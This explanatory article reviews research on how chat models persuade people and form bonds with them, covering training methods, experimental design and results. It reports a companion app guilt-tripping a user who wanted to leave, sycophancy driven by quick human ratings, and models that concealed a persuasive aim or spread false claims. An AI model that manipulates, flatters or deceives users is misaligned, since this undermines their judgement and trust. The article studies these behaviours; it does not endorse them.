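# Persuasion and relationship-building by chat models in long conversations

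## What is a chat-tuned model, and how could talking to one change a person?

A chat-tuned model is a language model (a program that predicts text) that its developer has trained further to hold conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used product of this kind; Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are others. The user writes or speaks a message and the model replies, which together make one turn. A conversation can run to dozens of turns, and the user can continue it the next day.

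After talking to a chat-tuned model, some people change their opinion about a tax or a vaccine, or do something they would not otherwise have done. Some come to look forward to the conversations, confide in the model and miss it when a company withdraws it. Researchers measure these two kinds of outcome in different ways.

### How many people talk to chat models

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September, by the company's own count, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported slightly more for ChatGPT in early December. Surveys give a better idea of what people do with the products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them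 daily, mostly to look things up or to work. In the same survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% used them for companionship, which would be roughly ten million people (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

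British figures are higher, partly because the questions are broader. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use (68%) was on general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5% was on products designed for companionship.

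Enock and Margetts (2026) found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 20.2% of their respondents had used an AI companion, a character-based service such as Replika or Character.AI, though nearly a third of those had tried one only once or twice. The 20.2% figure is probably too high for the UK as a whole, because they recruited online and 92.7% of their sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey they cite.

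### From text predictor to conversational partner

Developers begin with a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it.

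Although nothing in that formula concerns conversation, predicting the next line of a forum quarrel or a doctor's letter requires some grasp of how such a writer would continue. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say. At this stage, a model given a question may answer it or continue with five more questions, as in an exam paper.

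All training after this first pass over text is called post-training. Developers usually start by collecting example dialogues in which an assistant answers well and training the model on them with the same next-token rule. The model learns the form of a conversation and the assistant's way of speaking.

Next, human raters compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives every reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The chat model then generates many replies, and the developers adjust it towards the ones that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Some developers also train the model using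 a written set of principles, a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI.

Companies use these same steps to give the assistant a personality. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a critical part of commercial post-training that academic researchers had hardly studied, and releases an open version of the procedure.

According to the Persona Selection Model, proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2026 and summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters during its initial training, and post-training selects and refines one of them to be the assistant. Lu and colleagues provide some support for this. They had three models with downloadable parameters play up to 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activations, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three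 models, the main direction ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and consultant, with the default assistant at the consultant end.

For one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, Lu and colleagues could also examine the version from before post-training. The directions were nearly identical, which fits the idea of selection. Some of the match may come from the text they used, though, because they ran the earlier version on text that the post-trained one had written. They also conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character, so it can slip away from that character in some conversations, which they call persona drift.

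Three other parts of a chat product matter in a long conversation. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the product places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. It can set a name, tone, role or goal. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Ordinary chat products don't change the model's parameters during a conversation, so the model "remembers" the start of a chat only because the software feeds it the transcript again at every turn. For memory between sessions, the software saves notes or old conversations and inserts the relevant parts into the new context, so the model can ask about a user's sick father a month later.

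### Why quick ratings favour pleasing replies

A rater comparing two replies can tell within seconds which is clearer, warmer or more agreeable. Checking a medical claim takes much longer, and nobody can know that day whether the advice will look good in a month. The reward model learns whatever distinguished the preferred replies, including qualities that only pleased the raters, and training then moves the chat model towards those qualities. Raters also reward accuracy, and developers write guidelines to make them look for it, but training still rewards charm more consistently than accuracy because raters can see charm in every comparison and errors only in some.

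Kirk and colleagues argue that developers train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. In their trial, UK adults talked to one of several versions of the same model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were relationship-seeking, with simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. After the first session, people rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A company that collected only first-day ratings would have overestimated how much users would keep enjoying the friendlier model.

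The trial does not show that rating-based training made commercial models friendlier, because the researchers set the level of friendliness by directly altering the model's internal activations. They did find that relationship-seeking scores, as judged by another language model, rose by almost one point a year on a scale of 1 to 10 across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Deliberate character training could also explain some of that rise.

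### Fluency, persona and responsiveness

Chat models have three features that could plausibly give them influence over a person, and an invented exchange makes them easier to see.

Ines, who owns a bakery, writes one evening that she will vote against closing her street to cars because her morning customers drive. The model answers, "Then the hours before nine matter most to you. Do those customers stop for two minutes or leave the car all day? The plan treats short stops and all-day parking differently." She says they stop for two minutes. The model replies, "The draft keeps four short-stay bays at your end of the street. I'd still be wary of the delivery rules and press the council on them before voting either way." Three evenings later she comes back to complain about a broken oven. The model helps her with that and then asks, in the same dry and practical tone, whether the council answered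 her about deliveries.

Fluency is how easily a text reads. Fluent text has correct grammar, clear order, the right register, and no hesitation. A text can be fluent whether or not its facts are correct. The sentence about the four bays would read just as smoothly if the plan had no bays.

A persona is the character a model presents, including its tone, stated identity and opinions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term as what stays the same about a speaker across documents, such as traits, values and style. Under this definition, someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be recognisably the same person. Persona consistency means that the character stays the same when the subject changes. Ines, for example, gets the same blunt adviser on both evenings, with the same reservation about deliveries.

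Responsiveness is how much each reply depends on what the person has just said. A leaflet about the street plan would have had to guess Ines's objection, whereas the model asked her about it and dropped the arguments that did not apply. Responsiveness differs from personalization, which means giving the model information about the user, such as age or political party, so that it can tailor its replies. A model can respond closely to Ines without knowing anything about her beforehand.

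### ELIZA and the habit of treating computers as people

People responded socially to computers long before the machines could write well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranged the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist and would answer a remark about being unhappy with a question about the unhappiness. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This is one anecdote, but a little responsiveness in a familiar role was apparently enough to draw a social response from her, even though ELIZA had no knowledge and almost no fluency.

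Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University tested this observation in experiments in the 1990s, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one experiment, students were tutored by a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same machine were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people are more polite to someone's face. Youngme Moon found in 2000 that people disclosed more intimate things to a computer that first displayed some details about itself. The participants did not believe that the machines had feelings. Nass and Moon proposed that a few social cues, such as language and turn-taking, trigger habits that people apply without thinking.

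Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and did not find the effect. She suggested that it may occur only with technology that is still new to people. Chat models are new, and they supply far more social cues than a desktop tutor did. The older work is therefore a reason to expect people to respond to them socially, but a poor guide to how strong those responses will be.

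### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can weigh. If the short-stay bays exist and Ines changes her vote because of them, the model has persuaded her. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and it can do so without any false statements. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) quotes a companion app's reply to a user who was trying to leave, "I exist solely for you, remember?" The reply appeals to the user's guilt and gives no reason to stay.

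Deception means leading someone to a false belief to serve some other aim. If a campaign had instructed the model to win votes and the model then made up the bays, that would be deception. Language models also make things up with no such aim, and Ines would be just as misinformed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or avoid challenging the user. A sycophantic model would have told her at the outset that she was right and the plan was a disgrace, pushing her only towards the view she already held.

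These categories overlap, and you can't distinguish them with a survey that records only how far Ines moved on a scale. Philosophers also usually require intention for both deception and manipulation, and it is disputed whether a model has intentions. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by classifying the tactic, so a guilt appeal when a user says goodbye counts as manipulative regardless of what produced it.

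### Changing an opinion and forming a bond

A person's opinion about a particular claim can change within ten minutes, with a model they never use again, and a researcher can detect the change by putting the same question to a comparison group. A bond with the other party to the conversation usually takes repeated contact. De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, takes his criteria for a bond from attachment theory, which began as the study of infants and their carers. An attached person seeks to stay close to the other, suffers when separated, turns to the other for comfort, and draws enough security from the relationship to do things elsewhere. He argues that users of companion apps show all four signs, though he calls the evidence for the last the most tentative.

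Under this definition, enjoyment alone does not count as a bond. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking a conversation from wanting more of it, because people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less.

Persuasion and bonding can each happen without the other. Ines might change her vote and feel nothing for the model, while someone else might depend on a companion that has never argued with them. A bond could still make persuasion easier, because the person may trust the model or have told it about themselves.

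How close people feel to a chatbot seems to depend a good deal on the kind of product. In a study that De Freitas describes, users of Replika, a companion app, said they felt closer to it than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. But people choose Replika because they want company, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the app itself.

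## How is persuasion in a conversation measured?

To find out whether a chat model changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person would have thought without the conversation. They can't observe this for a single person, so they randomly choose some members of a large group to talk to a model, then compare their average opinion afterwards with that of the rest.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments of this kind in the UK, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Their design is a good example of the standard method. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

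### The standard experiment, step by step

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Each candidate wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and GPT-4 screened out incoherent answers. The consent form warned people that they might talk to an AI model.

Each person then received one issue at random and rated it before any persuasion took place. One issue was whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. People rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they supported the policy, how strongly they thought it a bad idea, and how strongly they expected good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating so that a high score always meant support. Ratings of 40, 65 and 45 would become 40, 35 and 45, an average of 40. People also explained their view in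 their own words.

The researchers then randomly assigned people either to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, or to one of the models. For people assigned to a model, they also randomized whether the person had a conversation or read a 200-word message, whether the model received information about the person, and which strategy it followed. The model was instructed to win the person over to a fixed position without revealing that aim. If the person already agreed, the model was to make them agree more strongly.

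There were eight strategies:

- information, which meant leading with facts and evidence that were new to the person
- deep canvassing, which meant drawing out the person's views before arguing
- storytelling
- norms, which meant showing that similar or respected people agree
- moral reframing, which meant tying the position to the person's own values
- debate, with techniques taken from speeches in the British parliament
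- a mixture, in which the model could use any of these
- no strategy beyond an instruction to be as persuasive as possible

Conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns. People earned their fixed fee after two turns but stayed for an average of 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again, explained any change, and rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and feeling understood. A final page stated that an AI had written the messages to persuade them.

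The first of the three experiments mainly compared models of very different sizes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained a set of openly available models in the same way on 100,000 example dialogues, and they call only these models "chat-tuned." In the second experiment, they trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. One was to have a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model to predict how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the listener, so that the system could send the one with the largest predicted effect. The third experiment applied the reward model to commercial models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

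Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment. They often refer to these as 76,977 participants.

### From two ratings to a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is a difference between two averages:

persuasive effect = (average second rating in the persuasion group) − (average second rating in the control group)

Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people in Ines's town about closing her street to cars. Half are in a persuasion group and half in a control group, and both groups start at an average of 48. After the conversations, the persuasion group averages 60 and the control group 50, so the effect is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points (pp). The persuasion group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because people reconsidered the question or saw a headline that day. Without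 a control group, the researchers would have attributed all 12 points to the model.

This subtraction is valid because people are assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance in age, party or stubbornness. Chance differences shrink as the groups grow, but they can still be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 500 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference in average ratings is about 3.7 points.

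Researchers narrow the margin by using the first rating. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression, which in its simplest form is

second rating = a + τ × T + β × first rating + error

where T is 1 for someone in the persuasion group and 0 for someone in the control group, and τ is the persuasive effect. Most of the variation in people's second ratings was already there in their first ones, and the regression removes it. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the margin in the example falls from 3.7 points to about 1.6. Getting it down to one point would still take about 1,300 people per group, so a study that compares many models and eight strategies needs tens of thousands of responses.

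An effect of 10 pp does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The points belong to the rating scale, and very different shifts can produce the same average:

| What happens in the group | Average before | Average after | People who cross 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 20 to 30 | 20 | 30 | none |
| Everyone moves from 45 to 55 | 45 | 55 | all |
| One in ten moves from 0 to 100, the rest stay at 40 | 36 | 46 | 10% |

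In the UK experiments, part of the average also came from people who already agreed and became more certain, so researchers have to count separately how many people changed sides.

### Passive and active controls

A passive control group answers the questions twice with no conversation in between. Comparing people who talked with the model to this group gives the effect of the whole experience, which includes the arguments but also ten minutes of pleasant attention and the feeling of having thought hard about something.

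An active control group also talks to a model, but about something else. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used such a group in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. A participant in this group might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid and then discuss whether dogs are better than cats. Comparing this group with the persuasion group isolates the effect of what the model said about social media.

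Their study needed a control group for another reason. The model always argued against the participant's starting position, supporting the claim if the first rating was 50 or below and opposing it otherwise. They scored the change as

(second rating − first rating) × s

where s is 1 if the model argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against. Someone who goes from 70 to 55 therefore scores 15. But people do not use a 100-point scale consistently. Someone whose settled view is about 60 may happen to answer 70 the first time and 60 the second. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle, and here the middle is always where the model is pushing. Without a control group, the drift would look like persuasion. The control group in this study seems to have been very small, though. The comparison covers 171 people, of whom 162 were in the three persuasion groups, which would leave nine.

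A third kind of comparison uses a static message, a persuasive text that the person reads but cannot reply to. It measures how much the conversation adds to the argument. For this, Hackenburg and colleagues left out the control group and directly compared people who had a conversation with people who read a message.

### Follow-up surveys and behaviour

An opinion given two minutes after a conversation may not last, so Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same questions again a month after their first experiment. Dividing the later effect by the immediate one gives the share that lasted. For one set of GPT-4o conversations, the effect was 8.80 percentage points immediately and 3.17 a month later, so 36% remained. This calculation covers only people who answered both surveys, who may differ from those who didn't return.

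Ratings also take little effort to give, so some researchers record what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gathered 17,950 responses in two experiments for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Another common measure is whether someone gives money to a charity after a conversation about it.

Percentage points are easier to interpret for a yes-or-no action than for a rating. If 30% of the control group and 40% of the persuasion group sign a petition, the effect is 10 percentage points, meaning that ten more people in every hundred acted. Actions are also harder to fake out of politeness than ratings, especially if they cost money. But the actions that fit into an online survey are small, and giving away part of a study payment is very different from changing a vote.

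### Counting and checking claims

Researchers also study what the model said, partly because the number of factual claims may help explain why some conversations persuade more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 91,000 conversations, too many to read, so they used language models to analyze them.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 messages. It was told to leave out common knowledge and to write each claim so that it made sense by itself, with the country and date included. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and cited its sources. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, so a half-true claim rated 51 counted the same as a plain fact.

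To test the automated procedure, two professional fact-checkers did the same work on 198 messages. Their results correlated with the machine results at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

These are good figures, but they leave some doubt about the absolute level of accuracy. A correlation shows that two judges put messages in a similar order, but it would be the same if one judge always scored them ten points higher. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, but the method was then used to judge 18 other models. Comparisons between conditions are therefore safer than absolute figures such as "81% of claims were accurate".

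### What before-and-after ratings miss

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can show that an opinion changed, but not when. Someone whose rating goes from 30 to 50 may have been persuaded by the first message and ignored the rest, or may have risen to 70 and then had second thoughts.

Moore and colleagues built a web platform, PersuasionTrace, to record how people's ratings of a claim change during a conversation. They analysed 255 rounds, each with a first survey, one conversation and a final survey. The participants were from the US and recruited through Prolific, and GPT-5 was the persuader. In the main design, the conversation had exactly four turns, and participants rated the claim again after each message from the model. This gave six ratings per person instead of the standard two. In another version, participants discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether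 to leave a job, for 2 to 10 turns.

The ratings of the 84 people fell into two patterns. On a scale from 0 to 1, 44 people hardly moved, ending an average of 0.04 closer to the model's position. The other 40 moved by 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The average over everyone, about 0.23, describes neither group well. However, the groups were found with k-means, which always sorts people into as many groups as the researcher asks for, so this result does not establish that there are two kinds of people.

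They also had GPT-5.1 score each of the persuader's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Heavier use of appeals to authority was associated with less persuasion, both among 32 of their own participants and in 750 debates from an earlier study. But the appeals were not randomly assigned, so the model may have cited more experts because people were already resisting it.

Asking for someone's opinion repeatedly can also change their answers. A person who states an opinion six times in ten minutes may try to be consistent, or may pay more attention to their own doubts than they would in an ordinary chat. Standard ratings interfere less with the conversation but give less detail about it.

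### Linear probes on transcripts

A way to follow a conversation without interrupting it is to analyse the transcript afterwards. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, did this with linear probes. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. With two possible answers, it estimates

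p(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights that training adjusts until the probe separates conversations that succeeded from ones that failed.

One study trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3b, a small open-weight model, using invented dialogues that GPT-4o had written, roughly 100 of each kind. It then passed transcripts through the model and applied the probes after every turn to the conversation up to that point. This took very little computation, because a probe is tiny and the activations only have to be computed once.

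In one of the two test sets, one person tried to persuade another to donate to a charity, and success was determined from donation records. These conversations ran for about 20 turns, starting with small talk and ending with goodbyes, and the probe separated successes from failures best around the middle. In the other test set, which consisted of dialogues written by language models, the probe did best on the last one or two turns.

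In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose at "Have a nice day!" because the probe scored politeness as agreement. A related personality probe wrongly rated a person as less agreeable when they asked a clarifying question.

The test also has weaknesses. Persuasion had succeeded in most of the original conversations, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful ones, and a probe could score well partly by recognising machine-written text. The labels for the type of appeal were also unreliable. GPT-4 and a human annotator had an agreement score of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is a reason for caution about the similar labels in PersuasionTrace. Probes can help researchers find the turns worth reading, but they can't yet replace asking people what they think.

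### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and there are ethical limits on what a model may try on them. Many researchers therefore have a second language model play the person. The first model argues, the second replies and reports its "opinion", and thousands of these conversations can run overnight.

Results from simulated participants are only useful if the participants change their minds as real people would. Moore and colleagues compared simulated participants with their human ones. A judge model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and the ratings given at each turn, then scored how human the participants seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Real participants scored 80. An ordinary language model playing a participant scored about 65, and describing the structure of a person's beliefs in its prompt did not raise the score.

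They then built a simulated participant with an explicit set of beliefs. For example, the claim that social media make people stupid might be linked to a belief that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments, and each argument raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. This version scored 81.

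That score is encouraging, but the judge is itself a language model, and it assesses only whether a conversation looks human. A simulated person could look human and still be twice as easy to persuade as a real one. In another of their tests, the ordinary simulated participant moved 0.076 towards what they call a naive persuader, while the one with explicit beliefs moved 0.069 away from it. The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of leading models as persuaders, so a developer who tested a new model on only one kind of simulated user could misjudge whether it was more persuasive than the last one.

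The probe study also supports this, since persuasion appeared at a different stage in machine-written conversations than in human ones. Some of that difference comes from how the two sets were built, because the human conversations included greetings and goodbyes while the machine-written ones went straight to the argument.

Simulated users are good enough for finding faults in an experiment or choosing which prompts to try on people. Estimating how much a conversation would persuade real people requires human participants, at least until someone shows that the simulator predicts human results on the same task.

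### Paid participants

People who take surveys for money are not a random sample of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their main results to match the UK census on age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes. People who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable typing to a machine, or more willing to consider a stranger's argument, than others of the same age, sex and education. The screening question also removed people who would not or could not write a coherent answer.

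Hackenburg and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons found similar results in paid and nationally representative samples. They conclude that the ranking of treatments should carry over to the wider population even if the exact effect sizes do not.

### Demand effects

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. The standard design makes guessing easy, because people answer the same questions before and after reading a one-sided argument. Anyone who took part in a second UK experiment had also already read a page explaining that the first one was about persuasion, so they might have tried to help the researchers or resisted being persuaded.

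A control group doesn't correct for participants' eagerness to please the researcher, because its members have heard no argument and so can't guess which answer is wanted. Comparing two persuasive strategies helps more. If people given information and people given stories are equally eager to please, subtracting one group's result from the other's cancels out the effect of that eagerness. Differences between strategies are therefore more trustworthy than the effect of any one strategy measured against the control group. Follow-up surveys and actions that cost participants money also help, since fewer people will keep up a polite answer for a month or pay to support it. A researcher can also measure the problem directly by telling some participants which result is expected and seeing how far their answers shift.

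### Dropout

Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if participants finish the study. If the people most annoyed by the model leave before giving a second rating, those who remain are the ones who liked it, so the average rating rises even if nobody changed their mind.

In the UK experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with each missing second rating replaced by the person's first one, which assumes that the conversation had no effect on them. The effect of GPT-4o in the first experiment fell from 8.43 to 8.15 pp, and their main conclusions held. Under the harsher assumption that 3.5% of a group left and each of them would have moved 20 points away from the model's position, the average would fall by only a further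 0.7 points. Dropout is a much greater risk in studies that last for weeks, where far more people can leave.

### Forced attention

Participants in these experiments could stop after two turns, and most continued. But they were doing a paid task on a topic a researcher had chosen, with nothing else on the page. Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot's political argument, change the subject or never open the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on what their results imply, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long and demanding political conversation with a model.

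The experiment therefore estimates the effect of a conversation if it takes place. If that effect is 10 percentage points but only 2% of voters would have such a conversation, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. Even this estimate could be too high or too low, because people who seek out a political argument may have firmer opinions than the average participant, or may want help making up their minds.

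## How persuasive are chat models compared with written messages and skilled people?

In UK experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with chat models to written messages. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 pp more than its written messages did, making them 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 pp, or 52%. These figures imply that a message alone moved opinions by about 7 pp. A seven-turn conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from responding to the person.

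Earlier and smaller studies did not find this advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial US political issues. Neither messages tailored to the reader nor an interactive exchange was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. However, a small study can easily miss a gain of 3 percentage points.

### Conspiracy beliefs

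In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a chat model could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, a harder target than policy opinions. Earlier research had found that corrections usually have modest effects on such beliefs, and often little or none on committed believers. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, and each participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They rated it again after discussing it with a GPT-4 model that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

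In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations worked by removing or changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment covered 1,290 US adults who held a conspiracy belief. In the standard version of the conversation, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
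| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less persuasive than the standard one. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so it would have missed the effect of a warning that made the model a fifth less persuasive.

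In the second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the model about firefighters, the US medical system, or cats and dogs. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The average rating afterwards was 65.9, so most people still leaned towards believing the theory.

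A third group read a single message the model wrote in reply to their own reasons for believing. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Together with the UK results, this suggests that a conversation is between a quarter and a half more persuasive than a good message. The gain is less certain for conspiracy beliefs, because the interval above just includes no gain.

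The same skill can spread false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues reported in another paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

### The election experiments

Opinions about candidates should be harder to change than opinions about little-known policies, because voters have already heard so much about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

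Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that conversations with chat models moved potential voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less. On a 100-point scale, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved by about 10 points. American voters may have had firmer opinions because both candidates were so familiar. Even so, models often did better than television advertisements, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions*.

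Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects may not carry over to real political settings, according to the press release from Nature Asia (2025). Warning participants probably matters less than one might expect, since it changed little in the conspiracy experiment. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured what people said about the candidates, and a 4-point shift in a rating may not change any votes. The models also made factual errors, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries.

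### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing models with people of different skill levels. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated one of ten UK policy positions, talked to a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether the partner was a person or a model. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a model. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to lead with information.

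The people who competed with the models came from four backgrounds:

- 132 ordinary people recruited online
- 87 people who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament
- 56 debaters who had competed at world championship level
- 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

The researchers tried to give the experts a fair chance. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. Each debater held about five practice conversations with real listeners, without feedback on how persuasive these were. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues seven days ahead.

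The models were more persuasive than every group. Across the first two experiments they moved opinions by 13.9 pp, 6.0 pp more than the debaters did. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 pp compared with the control group, but the models beat them by 5.9 pp, moving opinions nearly twice as far. No individual person did better than the models. Persuaders within a group differed little from one another, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 pp, so even an unusually good debater would have fallen well short of the models.

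In the second experiment, 43 debaters used a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The models still led by 4.1 percentage points. Coaching may have closed about a third of the 6.0-point gap, but that figure comes from a different experiment. The coached debaters matched a model only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited it to human-length messages.

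In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models' lead over people who used this approach was again 6.0 pp.

The chat software put human persuaders at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, though real campaigners can paste in prepared answers. Persuaders also couldn't start typing until the listener had replied. A debater took 95 seconds on average to send 54 words, while a model sent 294 words almost at once. In the first two experiments, more listeners dropped out of the human conversations than the AI ones, but the models were still more persuasive when the researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left.

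Text chat is also unfamiliar to canvassers, who normally work face to face. The experiments don't show how a model would compare with a person in the same room, or with experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that models may not have the same advantage over a friend or a family doctor, whose messages gain influence from an existing relationship.

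### Why an older meta-analysis found no difference

These results seem to contradict *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). It combined 12 comparisons between language models and people, from 7 studies with 17,422 participants, into one estimate and found practically no difference in persuasiveness.

The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size. The combined g was 0.02 in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, a g of 0.02 is 0.6 points. The models' 6-point lead over the debaters would be a g of about 0.2 on the same scale, well outside the interval.

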